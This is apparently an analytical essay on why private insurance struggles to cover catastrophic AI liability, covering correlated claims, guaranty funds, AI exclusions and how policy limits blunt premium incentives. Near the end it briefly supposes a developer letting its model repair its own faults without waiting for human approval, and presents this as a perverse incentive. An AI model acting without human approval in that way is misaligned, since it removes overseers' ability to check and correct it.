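The European Central Bank has modeled how disappointing AI revenue could spread through private credit, which is lending by funds and other investors instead of banks. Insurers lost around 4% of their assets in that scenario, according to the summary in Shaping Tomorrow's *Off the Books* (2026). If American property and casualty insurers lost the same share of their $3.1 trillion in assets, they would lose $124 billion, again about a tenth of their surplus. Insurers with less surplus relative to their assets would lose a larger share of it. For an insurer whose surplus was 10% of its assets, a 4% loss would wipe out 40% of the surplus.

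These figures describe a financial slump, which would not by itself trigger a liability policy. They matter for wrong-way risk only if the catastrophe that creates the claims also lowers the value of AI investments. That seems likely if the catastrophe leads governments to shut down models or customers to abandon them, and less likely if investors blame it on one careless deployer. An insurer that owns shares in Anthropic and also sells it liability cover faces a more specific form of this risk, because a disaster at the company could both produce claims and reduce the value of the shares.

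Trout and colleagues argue that no insurer can fully protect itself against a crash in AI investment, because even an insurer with no direct AI exposure would lose money on its portfolio. The head of the BIS considers the AI boom a danger that could do more damage than past crashes (Stirling, *AI 'Arms Race' Still Poses Global Stability Risk, BIS Chief Says*, 2026). In October the Bank of England was considering a stress test, a simulated crisis, to examine AI's effect on the financial sector (Claims Journal, *Bank of England Considers Stress Testing AI's Effect on the Financial Sector*, 2026).

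Insurers that cover data center buildings may also have helped to finance them, according to the rating agency AM Best (2026). Other insurers cover the lenders against default, and a broker quoted in Insurance Business' *AI data centres put insurers' capacity and credit risk under stress test* says this market is starting to run short of capacity. Beinsure's *HSBC Holdings seeks credit risk insurance for AI data center loans* (2026) reports that the bank has been exploring such cover for its data center loans. An insurer selling it takes on a risk much like the one AIG took on mortgages, because many borrowers could default together if AI companies stop paying rent on their data centers.

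Insurers' own use of AI could also make them less able to pay claims. EIOPA, the European Union's insurance regulator, found that most current uses were operational, but warned that future uses in underwriting, investment and risk management "could amplify existing systemic vulnerabilities" (quoted in European Pensions' *EIOPA deep dives in five areas in financial stability report*). For example, an insurer might use a model to inspect the security of businesses that run the same model. If the inspection misses a flaw in that model, the insurer will charge those businesses too little and hold too little capital for their claims.

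The insurer might also have to switch off its claims system during the incident that produced the claims. That would delay payment without making the insurer insolvent, so it's a smaller problem than a collapse in its investments. But a hospital that could not pay its staff for a month might not be able to wait.

### What state guaranty funds would pay

Every American state has a guaranty fund that pays some of the unpaid claims against failed property and casualty insurers. These funds work well for ordinary insolvencies, such as the failure of a local car insurer, but they would do much less after an AI catastrophe.

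Most funds pay no more than a few hundred thousand dollars per claim, and $300,000 is a common cap. Many also refuse claims from wealthy policyholders, or pay the victims and then demand the money back from the policyholder. The threshold is often a net worth of $25 million or $50 million, and a large developer is worth far more than that. Some states make an exception for victims of a bankrupt policyholder, but the cap still applies. The funds generally exclude insurers outside a state's ordinary licensing system, and businesses often turn to those insurers to cover new or unusual risks.

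Nearly all guaranty funds raise their money after an insurer fails, by charging the surviving insurers. State law usually limits the charge to 1% or 2% of premiums a year. Suppose an insurer fails while owing $1 million to each of 10,000 victims, or $10 billion in total. If the guaranty fund covers at most $300,000 per victim, it owes them $3 billion. A 2% charge on $100 billion of premiums raises $2 billion a year, so the fund would need 18 months to collect the money. Meanwhile, the insurers it charges would be paying their own AI claims and perhaps losing money on AI investments.

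Hurricane Andrew strained this system in 1992 with insured losses of only about $15 billion. Florida's guaranty fund could not raise enough from its normal levy to cover the claims left by failed insurers, so the city of Homestead borrowed roughly half a billion dollars on its behalf, and the fund had years to repay the debt from later levies. This arrangement could work after an AI catastrophe only if lenders could still lend and insurers could still pay the levies.

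### The insurers that survived

Insurers have spread their risks much more widely since 1835. The San Francisco earthquake and fire of 1906 caused insured losses of about $235 million and bankrupted at least a dozen insurers, but many companies with business elsewhere paid their claims. Underwriters at Lloyd's of London alone paid around $50 million. Hurricane Andrew bankrupted about a dozen insurers, mostly small ones, while the large national companies survived. Customers of large, diversified insurers could reasonably have expected payment in both disasters.

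EIOPA (2026) found that European insurers had strong solvency positions and relatively limited total exposure to private credit, though it wanted supervisors to keep watching for concentrations. The NAIC says that state regulators are already monitoring American insurers' private credit investments and have tightened reporting and capital rules. These conditions make it less likely that a moderate fall in AI investments would bankrupt an insurer before it had paid its claims.

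Insurers may even help steady the market. In a paper for a European Central Bank conference, Slok (2026) argues that pension funds and insurers are better suited than banks to finance data centers, because their obligations also last for decades. He cites research that found insurers to be "safe hands" in downturns, able to hold investments while others sell. That argument is strongest for life insurers, which know roughly when they will have to pay. A liability insurer facing billions of dollars in sudden claims might have to sell investments during the slump.

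AIG's record is mixed evidence for the reply. Its swaps were sold by a financial unit outside ordinary insurance regulation, and its regulated insurance companies kept paying claims throughout the crisis. But its life insurers had lent out securities and invested much of the cash they received in mortgage-backed bonds, and they needed part of the rescue money to cover the losses.

Insurers can also survive a catastrophe by paying for little of it. They came through the COVID-19 pandemic in good financial health partly because many business policies excluded losses from viruses. They could survive an AI catastrophe by excluding AI losses or keeping their limits low. OpenAI's policy reportedly covers $300 million, which a large insurer can pay without any danger of failing, so wrong-way risk is a minor problem for that policy today.

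The risk will grow if insurers start to offer the much larger policies needed for cover to be useful in a catastrophe. Dividing a $50 billion policy among 50 insurers would reduce each one's share to $1 billion, which many could pay from surplus, but it would not protect them from a fall in AI shares and bonds that they all owned. Buyers avoid most of this problem when investors put up cash in advance, because they don't have to rely on the investors' future solvency. Even so, four catastrophe bonds ran into trouble in 2008 when Lehman Brothers, which had guaranteed the value of their collateral, collapsed.

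## Correlated exposure: many policies hit by one fault

Claims on an insurer's own policies can ruin it even if its investments hold their value. This happens when one fault triggers claims on many policies at once, which insurers call accumulation and economists call correlated exposure. Correlated exposure links claims to one another, whereas wrong-way risk links a claim to the finances of the company that owes it and so can exist in a single policy. A large enough insurer can survive correlated exposure.

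Suppose a flaw in one AI model costs 500 businesses $1 million each. An insurer with $20 billion of capital could easily pay these correlated claims, which total $500 million. If the same flaw hit 50,000 businesses, the insurer would owe $50 billion and fail. The correlated claims would then have caused the insolvency that makes wrong-way risk dangerous.

### What correlation does to the price

An insurer with 10,000 policies, each with a 1% chance every year of a $10 million loss, has promised to pay up to $100 billion. On average 100 policyholders claim each year, so its expected annual loss is $1 billion. The expected loss is the same if one fault causes all the claims, because a 1% chance of losing $100 billion also averages $1 billion.

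If the claims are unrelated, their number is seldom far from 100. The standard deviation, which measures the typical distance from the average, is √(10,000 × 0.01 × 0.99), or about 10 claims. A once-in-200-years total is 126 claims, or $1.26 billion, which is about 2.6 standard deviations above the average. Premiums cover the first $1 billion, and the insurer needs capital for the other $260 million.

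If one fault causes every claim, the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $100 billion in the other. It needs $99 billion of capital. Suppose capital costs 8% a year and the insurer has no other expenses:

premium = expected loss + 8% × (once-in-200-years loss − expected loss)

Premiums total $1.02 billion if the claims are unrelated and $8.9 billion if they are correlated. Each policyholder would pay $102,000 in the first case and $892,000 in the second to insure against the same 1% chance of the same loss. Almost 90% of the higher premium goes toward capital that the insurer hardly ever uses.

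The table adds two cases between these extremes. In every row, each policy has about a 1% chance of a claim, so the expected loss is $1 billion.

| How the claims arise | Once-in-200-years loss | Yearly premium |
|---|---|---|
| All claims are unrelated | $1.26 billion | $1.02 billion |
| Three separate faults could each hit 2,667 policies; claims on the rest are unrelated | $27 billion | $3.1 billion |
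| One fault hits all 10,000 policies | $100 billion | $8.9 billion |
| Claims are mostly unrelated, but there is a 0.1% chance of a fault that hits all 10,000 | Under $1.2 billion | $1.01 billion |

The last row has the lowest premium because the capital rule doesn't require the insurer to hold capital against a shared fault expected once in 1,000 years, even though that fault would bankrupt it. Correlation makes cover expensive only if the shared fault is fairly likely or the insurer chooses to hold more capital than the rule requires.

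Even a weak correlation between claims matters when an insurer has many policies. If n is the number of policies and ρ is the correlation between any two policies' claims (0 if unrelated, 1 if identical), the standard deviation of the total loss is √(1 + (n − 1)ρ) times what it would be if claims were unrelated. With 10,000 policies and a correlation of just 0.01, that factor is about 10, which would raise a standard deviation of $100 million to about $1 billion. Selling more policies barely reduces the risk per policy, because doubling their number would almost double the standard deviation, compared with an increase of 41% if claims were unrelated.

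### Why insurers may not share the risk

An insurer with too much correlated exposure would normally pass some of it to reinsurers or swap it with rivals. In 2009 the economists Rustam Ibragimov, Dwight Jaffee and Johan Walden showed why this can fail even when the industry has enough money. They described a "nondiversification trap", in which insurers neither offer catastrophe cover nor share the risk, although they would all gain if enough of them shared it at once. The trap can arise when losses are extreme and insurers have limited liability, meaning their owners can lose only the capital they put in.

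For example, ten insurers might have slightly more than $1 billion each, and each might cover a different region against a disaster that has a 1% chance of happening each year and would cost $10 billion. The disasters are unrelated. An insurer on its own has a 1% chance of failing each year. If two insurers split their risks equally, either disaster would cost each of them $5 billion, so their chance of failing doubles to about 2%. It reaches almost 5% if five insurers share their risks, and more than 8% if nine do.

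When the tenth insurer joins, each disaster costs an insurer only $1 billion, which it can survive. It now fails only if two disasters strike in the same year, which has about a 0.4% chance of happening. Everyone is safer, but no two insurers have a reason to start. Ibragimov, Jaffee and Walden therefore saw a possible role for a central agency that could get enough insurers to join together.

This remedy works because the ten disasters are unrelated. If one fault struck all ten regions, the insurers would together owe $100 billion and have little more than $10 billion, however they divided the losses. An agency trying to organize a pool for AI would first need to know how many separate risks there were to share.

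### How many customers share a fault

There may be few separate risks to share. Three companies supply the underlying models for more than 80% of AI deployments, according to Trout and colleagues. If they split that 80% evenly, a fault at one of them could reach about 27% of an insurer's AI customers, as in the second row of the table. Three insurers that shared only these three risks would still be in the trap. In the example above, each insurer's chance of failing would rise from 1% to about 3%. Reinsurers could do better by combining AI faults with hurricanes and earthquakes, which have different causes.

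Hospitals, lenders and law firms use the same few models, as CSIS points out, so spreading policies across industries protects insurers less than usual. Kevin Kalinich of the broker Aon told the Financial Times that insurers cannot afford an AI provider's mistake that becomes "1,000 or 10,000 losses."

Market share probably overstates how many customers a typical fault would harm. A flaw in a model's medical answers might injure patients without affecting a law firm that uses the same model. Customers also run different versions and add their own checks. But some events could cause losses for customers of many providers. A September 2026 study by Sasha Romanosky and Celine Robinson of the research organization RAND, which Hinton summarized in *RAND Read The Filings. Most Carriers Are Silent On AI Losses* (2026), describes several. One is an attack that works on many AI systems at once. Another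 is a legal shock, in which a court ruling makes a common practice unlawful and exposes every company that adopted it.

The closest precedent involved ordinary software. On July 19, 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Airlines canceled thousands of flights, and hospitals postponed appointments. The insurer Parametrix estimated that the outage cost Fortune 500 companies, excluding Microsoft, $5.4 billion. The risk-modeling company CyberCube put the insured loss at $400 million to $1.5 billion. Businesses bore much of the rest, partly because cyber policies often pay for lost income only if an outage lasts at least eight hours.

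The outage is good evidence that one supplier's mistake can harm thousands of unrelated businesses on the same morning. It is weaker evidence that such a mistake could bankrupt insurers, since they paid the claims comfortably. But a faulty AI model might be harder to catch. CrowdStrike withdrew its update within 78 minutes because crashed computers are easy to notice. A model that approved bad loans or missed tumors slightly too often might stay in use for months while losses built up at every customer.

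Past AI cases are little help in estimating the chance that a single fault will spread through thousands of businesses, because most of them concern other problems. In the litigation database that RAND examined, 150 of 249 generative AI lawsuits concerned intellectual property or how developers had trained their models. In a separate database of 713 incidents, 599 involved misinformation or deepfakes.

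### Modeling a catastrophe without a record

Insurers price hurricane cover with catastrophe models, which simulate thousands of possible storms and add up the damage each would do to insured buildings. A similar model for AI would need a list of possible faults, the probability of each, the customers it would affect and the cost to each customer.

CyberCube has started on the list by naming six families of AI events, according to Hinton. The other inputs are harder to find. Bolivar reports in *Gallagher Re identifies systemic risk from AI model failures* that the reinsurance broker thinks existing methods do not handle this kind of accumulation well.

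*The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) explains part of the difficulty. Hurricane damage rises with wind speed, but a flawed model has no obvious equivalent to wind speed. Public records of outages at AI companies are also too sparse to give reliable probabilities.

Insurers often don't know which customers a fault would affect. A 2025 survey of the Lloyd's insurance market, quoted by CSIS, found that insurers collected little data on customers' use of AI. *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, 2026) proposes that insurers run exercises on hypothetical disasters for severe AI risks, as the federal government already requires them to do for terrorism. Insurers would learn how many policies a given fault could affect, but not how likely the fault is.

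Insurers have a standard test for whether they can cover a new risk. Baruch Berliner, an actuary at the reinsurer Swiss Re, set out its nine criteria in 1982. They include whether losses occur at random, how large the worst loss could be and whether customers would accept the price. Jia, Eling and Wang (2025), in *Gen AI Risks for Businesses*, applied the test to generative AI for the Geneva Association, an insurance think tank. Generative AI failed three criteria: the largest possible loss, the average loss and information asymmetry (customers know more than the insurer about how risky they are). By CSIS's count, it had difficulties with five of the other criteria and passed only one.

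Jia and colleagues call their ratings subjective and offer them as a basis for discussion. Their nine criteria don't include independence between claims, though correlation affects several of them. They also warn that AI losses may hit many types of insurance at once. A single flaw could produce claims on a company's cyber, general liability and directors' liability policies, so an insurer that sells all three is less diversified than it seems.

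Leung and colleagues do test whether claims are independent. They compared 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions, using insurers' public statements. They judged that ordinary hallucination, where a model presents something false as fact, meets all six of their criteria for an insurable risk, but that the failure of a widely shared model does not meet three of them: the claims are not independent, the largest loss has no clear bound, and customers would not pay a premium that reflected the risk. None of the products in their sample covers losses that build up across many insurers' customers.

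The loss is bounded for an insurer that tracks the total of its policy limits, so the claim that it has no bound is too strong. In the example, the insurer can lose at most $100 billion, and it could halve that by selling half as many policies. The reinsurer Munich Re, which has insured the performance of AI models since 2018, sets a limit on each guarantee and receives regular reports that could reveal a cluster of failures early. But an insurer can add up its limits only if it knows which of its policies would pay for an AI loss.

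### Exclusions and silence

Many insurers do not know how much a shared AI fault could cost them, because they wrote their policies before AI was common and did not mention it. Cover for AI losses under such policies is called silent cover. An insurer might sell 100 AI policies with limits of $10 million and conclude that a shared fault could cost it $1 billion. If it also has 5,000 ordinary liability policies that don't mention AI, each with a $2 million limit, the same fault could cost it another $10 billion. It would have charged nothing for that exposure and held no capital against it.

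Allianz Commercial warned in November 2026 that, for this reason, confirmed AI claims understate insurers' exposure (Rosanes, 2026, *AI losses are hiding inside existing policies, Allianz Commercial warns*). CSIS cites an estimate that more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents is silent.

Silent cover caused a long dispute over NotPetya, malicious software that spread around the world in 2017. The drugmaker Merck claimed about $1.4 billion under its property policies, but insurers refused to pay, citing an exclusion for acts of war. New Jersey courts sided with Merck, and the last insurers settled in early 2024. Leung and colleagues recount that Lloyd's had meanwhile told its insurers to state plainly whether their policies covered cyber losses.

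Some insurers are now trying to settle the question for AI before a similar loss occurs. In January 2026, ISO, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, released three optional exclusions for generative AI. The broadest removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury," a category that includes defamation. The other two remove parts of the same cover, as Jergler explains in *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026). The definition of generative AI is wide enough to include any system trained on data that can create "content or responses," according to Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*.

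CSIS reports that more than 60 property and casualty insurers filed for AI exclusions in 2026. State regulators had approved over 80% of such requests from subsidiaries of large insurers, according to an April report in The Information. Some exclusions go well beyond ISO's. One from the insurer W.R. Berkley applies to "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a business could lose its cover merely because a plaintiff alleges that AI was used. In July, ISO's parent company confirmed that it was also drafting exclusions for AI agents, which act with little human supervision.

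These numbers show how many insurers want the option to exclude AI, and fewer may use it. AIG, for example, has said it has no current plans to use its exclusion. A co-founder of Testudo predicted that 95% of insurers would adopt the ISO exclusions immediately, but Testudo sells the cover those exclusions would remove. Alana McMullin, a lawyer who handles insurance disputes, told Jergler in July that nobody would know how widely insurers were using the exclusions until customers renewed their policies.

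RAND's study found that some insurers excluded AI and a few expressly covered it, but most did neither. RAND inferred the size of that last group by elimination, after identifying exclusions in the policy forms that insurers file with state regulators. ISO wording appears in more than 80% of American property and casualty policies, but RAND had no data on how many insurers had added its AI exclusions, so the group that did neither could be smaller than it looks. It is still likely to include many insurers that have never added up what one AI fault would cost them.

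Leung and colleagues found more express cover than silence, which seems to contradict RAND. Among the 461 threat-product pairings where the insurer's position was visible, 53% were covered, 28% were silent and 20% were excluded. But 14 of their 26 products were AI policies or extensions, which are a tiny part of the market. Their count also relied on marketing material, and a policy's terms may be less generous.

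Excluding all AI losses protects the insurer from a shared fault, but it also removes cover for unrelated accidents that are easy to pool. For now, Trout and colleagues recommend excluding only failures at the companies that supply the models. Lloyd's has similarly required cyber insurance policies since 2023 to exclude state-backed attacks that cripple a country's essential services. Leung and colleagues predict that exclusions for AI provider failures will appear, but do not report any in use.

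Such an exclusion would keep premiums low and insurers solvent. It would also leave thousands of businesses without cover in the one event that hit them all at once. They could seek compensation from the developer, but its contract might limit what it owed each of them to a year's fees. Insurance would fail in the worst cases because the policy excluded them, even if the insurer had enough money to pay.

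If insurers kept the cover and charged for the shared fault, most of the premium would come from deployers, who cannot repair a developer's model. Still, if a hospital saved $50,000 a year by choosing a safer model, developers would have a commercial reason to offer one. But if every insurer favored the same model, more customers would share its remaining faults, and correlated exposure would grow. A discount for keeping a second provider's model ready would avoid this, provided the hospital could switch in time.

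### The case that AI is insurable

The American law professors Abraham and Sharkey (2026) predict in *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence* that worries about insuring AI liability will prove "exaggerated or unwarranted." They note that existing policies already cover much of this liability without mentioning AI, and they expect explicit AI cover to grow as cyber insurance did. Cyber insurance also started small and is now a $16.6 billion business in the United States.

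Cyber insurance is a better comparison for AI insurance than some critics allow. CSIS argues that cyber losses mostly stay within individual organizations, while a flaw in an AI model could reach thousands of them. But NotPetya and the CrowdStrike outage also reached thousands of organizations, and cyber insurance survived both, so correlated exposure evidently does not prevent a market from forming.

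Fewer people are also warning about AI accumulation than the number of reports suggests. Kalinich and Romanosky both contributed to the plan by Trout and colleagues. According to Insurance Business' *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply*, some in the industry have questioned whether that plan overstates the danger, given its lead author's commercial interest in AI insurance. The plan's scenario of a catastrophe with $100 billion in direct damage is not a forecast.

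Silent cover is weaker support for Abraham and Sharkey's argument because it may last only until insurers notice it, and the rush to file exclusions suggests that many already have noticed it. Cyber insurers stayed solvent partly by keeping limits low and excluding the most widespread attacks, so their growth does not show that they would pay for a catastrophe. Their growth also does not show that they made their customers more secure.

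Customers want AI cover, but they may not be willing to pay what insurers would have to charge for correlated losses. Jia and colleagues surveyed 600 people who make insurance decisions for businesses. More than 90% saw a need for AI cover, and over two thirds would pay at least 10% more in premiums to get it, but the shared fault in the example raised the premium almost ninefold.

Abraham and Sharkey are probably right about everyday AI liability, where one business's bad output has little to do with another's. Insurers can pool such claims at close to their expected cost once they have enough data. That market could grow very large and still be too small to cover a fault that hit everyone. If AI insurance premiums totaled $16.6 billion a year, a $100 billion loss would use up six years of them, even if insurers paid no other claims.

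## How the premium misstates the largest risks

A developer's premium can be several times the insurer's expected payout and still barely fall when the developer makes a catastrophe less likely. An insurer never pays more than the policy's limit, so it has reason to charge for the chance that a disaster reaches the limit, but not for how far the losses could exceed it.

### Harm above the limit drops out

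Suppose a developer has a 2% chance each year of causing $0.5 billion of harm, a 0.2% chance of causing $50 billion and a 0.02% chance of causing $5 trillion. The expected annual harm is $10 million from the first, $100 million from the second and $1 billion from the third, so the least likely loss makes up 90% of the $1.11 billion total.

Before adding any loading, an insurer would charge:

premium = expected value of min(loss, M)

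M is the most the insurer can lose, and min(loss, M) is the smaller of the loss and M. If M is $1 billion, the insurer would pay $0.5 billion for the smallest loss and $1 billion for either of the others. The premium is 2% × $0.5 billion + 0.2% × $1 billion + 0.02% × $1 billion = $12.2 million. Only $0.2 million of that is for the $5 trillion catastrophe.

Halving the chance of the catastrophe averts $500 million of expected harm a year but saves the developer only $100,000 in premium. Halving the chance of the smallest loss averts $5 million of expected harm and saves $5 million in premium. A developer that looked only at its premium would spend up to 50 times as much on the second precaution, even though it averts one hundredth as much expected harm.

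A higher limit narrows the gap:

| Halving the yearly chance of | Expected harm averted | Premium saved with a $1 billion limit | With a $10 billion limit | With a $100 billion limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A $0.5 billion loss | $5 million | $5 million | $5 million | $5 million |
| A $50 billion loss | $50 million | $1 million | $10 million | $50 million |
| A $5 trillion loss | $500 million | $0.1 million | $1 million | $10 million |

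The total premium rises to $32 million with the $10 billion limit and $130 million with the $100 billion limit. At the higher limit, the developer saves a dollar for every dollar of expected harm it averts from the two smaller losses, but only two cents per dollar from the largest. It still gains five times as much by working to prevent the $50 billion disaster as the $5 trillion one. A $100 billion limit is also twice the loss that Trout and colleagues regard as almost uninsurable in private markets.

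The premium depends even less on the size of a catastrophe than on its probability. If the developer reduced the largest catastrophe's harm from $5 trillion to $500 billion without changing its probability, expected harm would fall by $900 million a year. The premium would not change under any of the three limits, because the insurer would still expect to pay the full limit just as often.

A developer could lower its premium by making its model more dangerous. Letting the model repair its own faults without waiting for human approval might halve the chance of the smallest loss but raise the chance of the largest from 0.02% to 0.03%. With the $1 billion limit, the developer would save $4.9 million in premium, while expected harm would rise by $495 million.

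The same thing happens if the policy has no limit but the insurer has little money. An insurer with $20 billion could promise to cover all $5 trillion and break even, before costs, on a premium of $54 million, because its owners would never lose more than $20 billion. A rival that intended to pay the full $5 trillion would have to charge $1.11 billion. A developer choosing on price would buy from the first insurer, so competition would tend to drive out anyone who charged for the full harm.

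### Shavell's model of a firm that cannot pay

Economists first worked out this arithmetic for companies without insurance. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, showed that someone with $30,000 will treat a $100,000 liability exactly like a $30,000 one. In his model, a firm chooses how much to spend on care, x, and the probability of an accident, p(x), falls as it spends more. If an accident causes harm h and the firm has assets y, the two totals to compare are:

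- cost to society = x + p(x) × h
- cost to the firm = x + p(x) × min(y, h)

The firm stops spending on safety when another dollar would save it less than a dollar in expected payments. If its assets are smaller than the harm, it reaches that point too soon. A developer with $200 billion in assets would value halving the chance of the $5 trillion catastrophe at $20 million a year, which is 4% of the expected harm this would avert.

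The shortfall can be smaller if the law holds firms liable only when they were negligent, or took less care than the courts require, because a firm that takes enough care then escapes liability altogether. Suppose courts would find any developer negligent unless it had halved the chance of the catastrophe. A developer that did this would avoid the whole 0.02% chance of losing $200 billion, so the precaution would be worth $40 million a year to it instead of $20 million. That is still far less than $500 million, and the courts would have to know which precautions to demand.

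Compulsory insurance puts more money at stake. *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) studies a rule that requires a party's assets and cover to total at least z. If insurers can observe how careful the party is and price accordingly, it behaves as though an accident would cost it z. For example, someone with $100,000 and a 1% chance of causing $1 million of harm expects to pay $1,000 without insurance. With $500,000 of cover, the same person pays a $5,000 premium. Cutting the chance of an accident by 0.1 percentage points then saves them $500 instead of $100, which is still less than the $1,000 of expected harm it prevents.

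In Shavell's model the insurers always pay, so the law can raise z to the full harm. No private insurer could cover a $5 trillion loss, and the richest developers already have more money than anyone would insure them for. If a developer with $200 billion also bought a $50 billion policy, halving the chance of the largest catastrophe would be worth only $25 million to it, up from $20 million.

A developer would also have to be forced to buy such a policy, unless it was unusually cautious. For the person with $30,000, 70% of the premium for full coverage would pay for liability that bankruptcy would otherwise have wiped out. Shavell concludes that a party indifferent to risk would buy only the minimum coverage the law required.

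Compulsory cover can make firms less careful if insurers cannot observe how much care they take. A developer with $50 billion of cover and a fixed premium would save nothing by preventing the $50 billion disaster. Paying the premium can also leave a firm with less to lose. In another of Shavell's examples, someone with $200,000 pays $30,000 for insurance against a liability that would still bankrupt them. With only $170,000 left to lose, that person takes less care. For this reason, Shavell finds that requiring firms to hold more assets can work better than requiring insurance.

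Trout doubts that the judgment-proof problem is the main reason AI developers take too little care. The model counts only a company's current assets and leaves out its future profits, among other things. This matters a lot for a developer whose shares are worth far more than its cash. If its shares were worth $2 trillion and its owners expected the largest catastrophe to wipe out that value, halving the chance of the catastrophe would be worth $200 million a year to them, compared with a $0.1 million saving on insurance.

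The owners' stake would matter less if the people running the company thought a catastrophe almost impossible. Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, treats such overconfidence as a reason for compulsory insurance, because the most successful developers may be those that most underestimate the danger, and a premium turns an uncertain future cost into a certain present one. But the premium in the example is only $12.2 million, against $1.11 billion of expected harm, so an overconfident developer could pay it without reconsidering the danger.

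In the same paper, Trout suggests that making developers liable for much more than $200 billion would probably lead them to do less without making them more careful. If so, leaving out the harm above that amount matters less than the size of the omission implies. But a developer with $200 billion at stake would spend at most $20 million a year to halve the chance of the largest catastrophe, while one that bore the full $5 trillion would spend up to $500 million a year. Trout's suggestion holds only if no useful precaution costs between $20 million and $500 million a year, and delaying a model's release for more testing could easily cost that much.

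### Why a high premium may not reward safety

Actual premiums would be much higher than $12.2 million because insurers would add loadings. Insurers told Trout that cover for AI catastrophes might be available up to a few hundred million dollars, at a yearly price of roughly 6% to 10% of the limit. Typical cyber insurance costs between 0.05% and 0.5% of its limit.

The cost of capital could explain a price that high. Suppose an insurer set aside enough capital to pay the full $1 billion limit, and that capital cost 8% a year, as in the earlier calculation for correlated claims. This would add $79 million to the premium, bringing it to about $91 million, or 9% of the limit. An insurer with many unrelated policies could set aside less capital and charge less.

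This loading hardly changes when the developer becomes safer, because the insurer has to keep $1 billion ready whether the chance of a claim is 2% or 1%. A developer half as likely to cause each of the three losses would pay about $86 million instead of $91 million, a discount of only 6%.

A premium can exceed the total expected harm without rewarding the right precautions. If an insurer charged 12% of a $10 billion limit, the developer would pay $1.2 billion a year, more than the $1.11 billion of harm it was expected to cause. Yet if the loading were flat, a developer that made the $5 trillion catastrophe impossible would save only $2 million. To avoid the rest of the premium, it would have to stop developing AI or, if the law allowed, go without insurance. A high premium might therefore force a careful start-up to close while a rich and careless rival paid it and continued.

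Premiums for property catastrophe insurance can be far higher than expected losses. StrategicRisk's *Market-based catastrophe risk price found to be 2.69 times the expected loss* reports on a World Bank study of about 250 catastrophe bonds, in which Morton Lane and Olivier Mahul found that investors charged 2.69 times the expected loss over the long term. The multiple was much higher for the risks that use most of the market's capacity, such as American windstorms.

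Froot (2001), in *The Market for Catastrophe Risk*, also found that reinsurance prices were high relative to expected losses, especially after a catastrophe. He thought the most likely causes were obstacles to raising capital and the market power of reinsurers. Insurers had bought relatively little reinsurance against the largest events. USAA, a big American insurer, had protected itself against smaller losses but remained relatively exposed to larger ones.

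When capital is scarce, prices can rise for customers who are no riskier than before. In slides on the market after Hurricane Katrina and two other storms in 2005, Froot (2007) compared premiums with the losses predicted by standard models. The price of protection against a US hurricane causing more than $50 billion of losses rose from 1.4 times the expected loss in 2005 to 6 times in 2006. The price of protection against a US earthquake causing more than $15 billion of losses rose from 1.7 to 3.5 times the expected loss, even though hurricanes do not make earthquakes more likely. A storm could also double an AI developer's premium, regardless of how safe its models were.

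A loading that multiplies the expected payout increases the reward for safety, unlike a flat loading. At six times the expected payout, the $1 billion policy would cost about $73 million. Halving the chance of the smallest loss would save the developer $30 million, and halving the chance of the largest would save $0.6 million. The saving on the largest loss is greater than it was without the loading, but the saving on the smallest is still 50 times as large. To make the saving on the largest loss equal the harm averted, the insurer would have to charge 5,000 times its expected payout for that loss, whereas the highest multiple in Froot's slides is 10.4.

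Insurers also want higher premiums when they are unsure how likely a loss is, as Howard Kunreuther, Robin Hogarth and Jacqueline Meszaros found in work that Trout cites. One motive is to avoid the winner's curse, in which the bidder who makes the most optimistic mistake wins the business. If three insurers put the expected payout at $6 million, $12 million and $18 million, and the middle estimate is right, the insurer that estimated $6 million will offer the lowest price, win the business and lose money. All three therefore have reason to add a margin for error.

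A developer could reduce an ambiguity loading by giving the insurer better evidence. Trout and colleagues recommend meaningfully lower premiums for companies that give outside testers deeper access to their systems. But because of the limit, evidence about everyday accidents would be more useful to the insurer than evidence about catastrophes. If the chance of the $5 trillion catastrophe were 0.2% instead of 0.02%, the expected payout under the $1 billion limit would rise by only $1.8 million. If the chance of the smallest loss were 4% instead of 2%, it would rise by $10 million.

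An insurer worried about its own survival would give catastrophes more weight, but it would still care more about the common ones than the enormous ones. Suppose the insurer has $10 billion and sells a $10 billion policy. Either of the two larger losses would ruin it, so its chance of ruin is 0.22% a year. Halving the chance of the $50 billion disaster would cut that to 0.12%, while halving the chance of the $5 trillion catastrophe would cut it only to 0.21%. A loading for the risk of ruin would therefore reward the first precaution ten times as much as the second, even though the second would avert ten times as much harm.

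Competition can instead push premiums too low. Trout expects that if the law required only modest cover, insurers might underprice it to win customers and collect data on losses. He also reviewed how insurers had priced the risks of cyberattacks, pandemics, nuclear accidents and terrorism. They did fairly well with dangers they knew about, even when the odds were uncertain, but suffered ruinous losses from dangers they had not considered and so could not add a loading for.

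### Charging for safety practices directly

An insurer could try to avoid these problems by inspecting the developer's safeguards and discounting the premium for good ones. It would at least not have to wait for claims, which would be too rare to show whether developers had reduced the risk. Twenty developers like the one in the example would together cause a $5 trillion catastrophe about once in 250 years, or once in 500 if they halved the chance.

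Trout and colleagues propose a way to set such prices for AI agents. The insurer multiplies the likely severity of an incident by its probability and by how much the customer uses the system. It then adjusts the result for the system's design and safeguards, the industry and the risk of correlated claims, and adds a profit margin. The insurer estimates the probability from tests under normal conditions. It estimates severity by hiring people to attack the system and recording the worst harm they can make it do.

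Insurers have based large discounts on inspections before. Nuclear insurers have varied premiums by up to about 40% depending on engineers' safety reports, and cyber insurers offer up to 25% off for excellent security. A 25% discount on the $91 million premium would save a developer about $23 million a year. That is 230 times what the developer would save if it halved the chance of the largest catastrophe and its premium fell only by the resulting drop in the insurer's expected payout.

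But the insurer would have little reason to offer that discount for a safeguard that worked only against catastrophes, because it would give up $23 million in premium to reduce its expected payout by $0.1 million. Better tests do not change this, because an insurer with a $1 billion limit would expect to pay the same for each incident even if testers found that a model could cause $5 trillion of harm instead of $50 billion.

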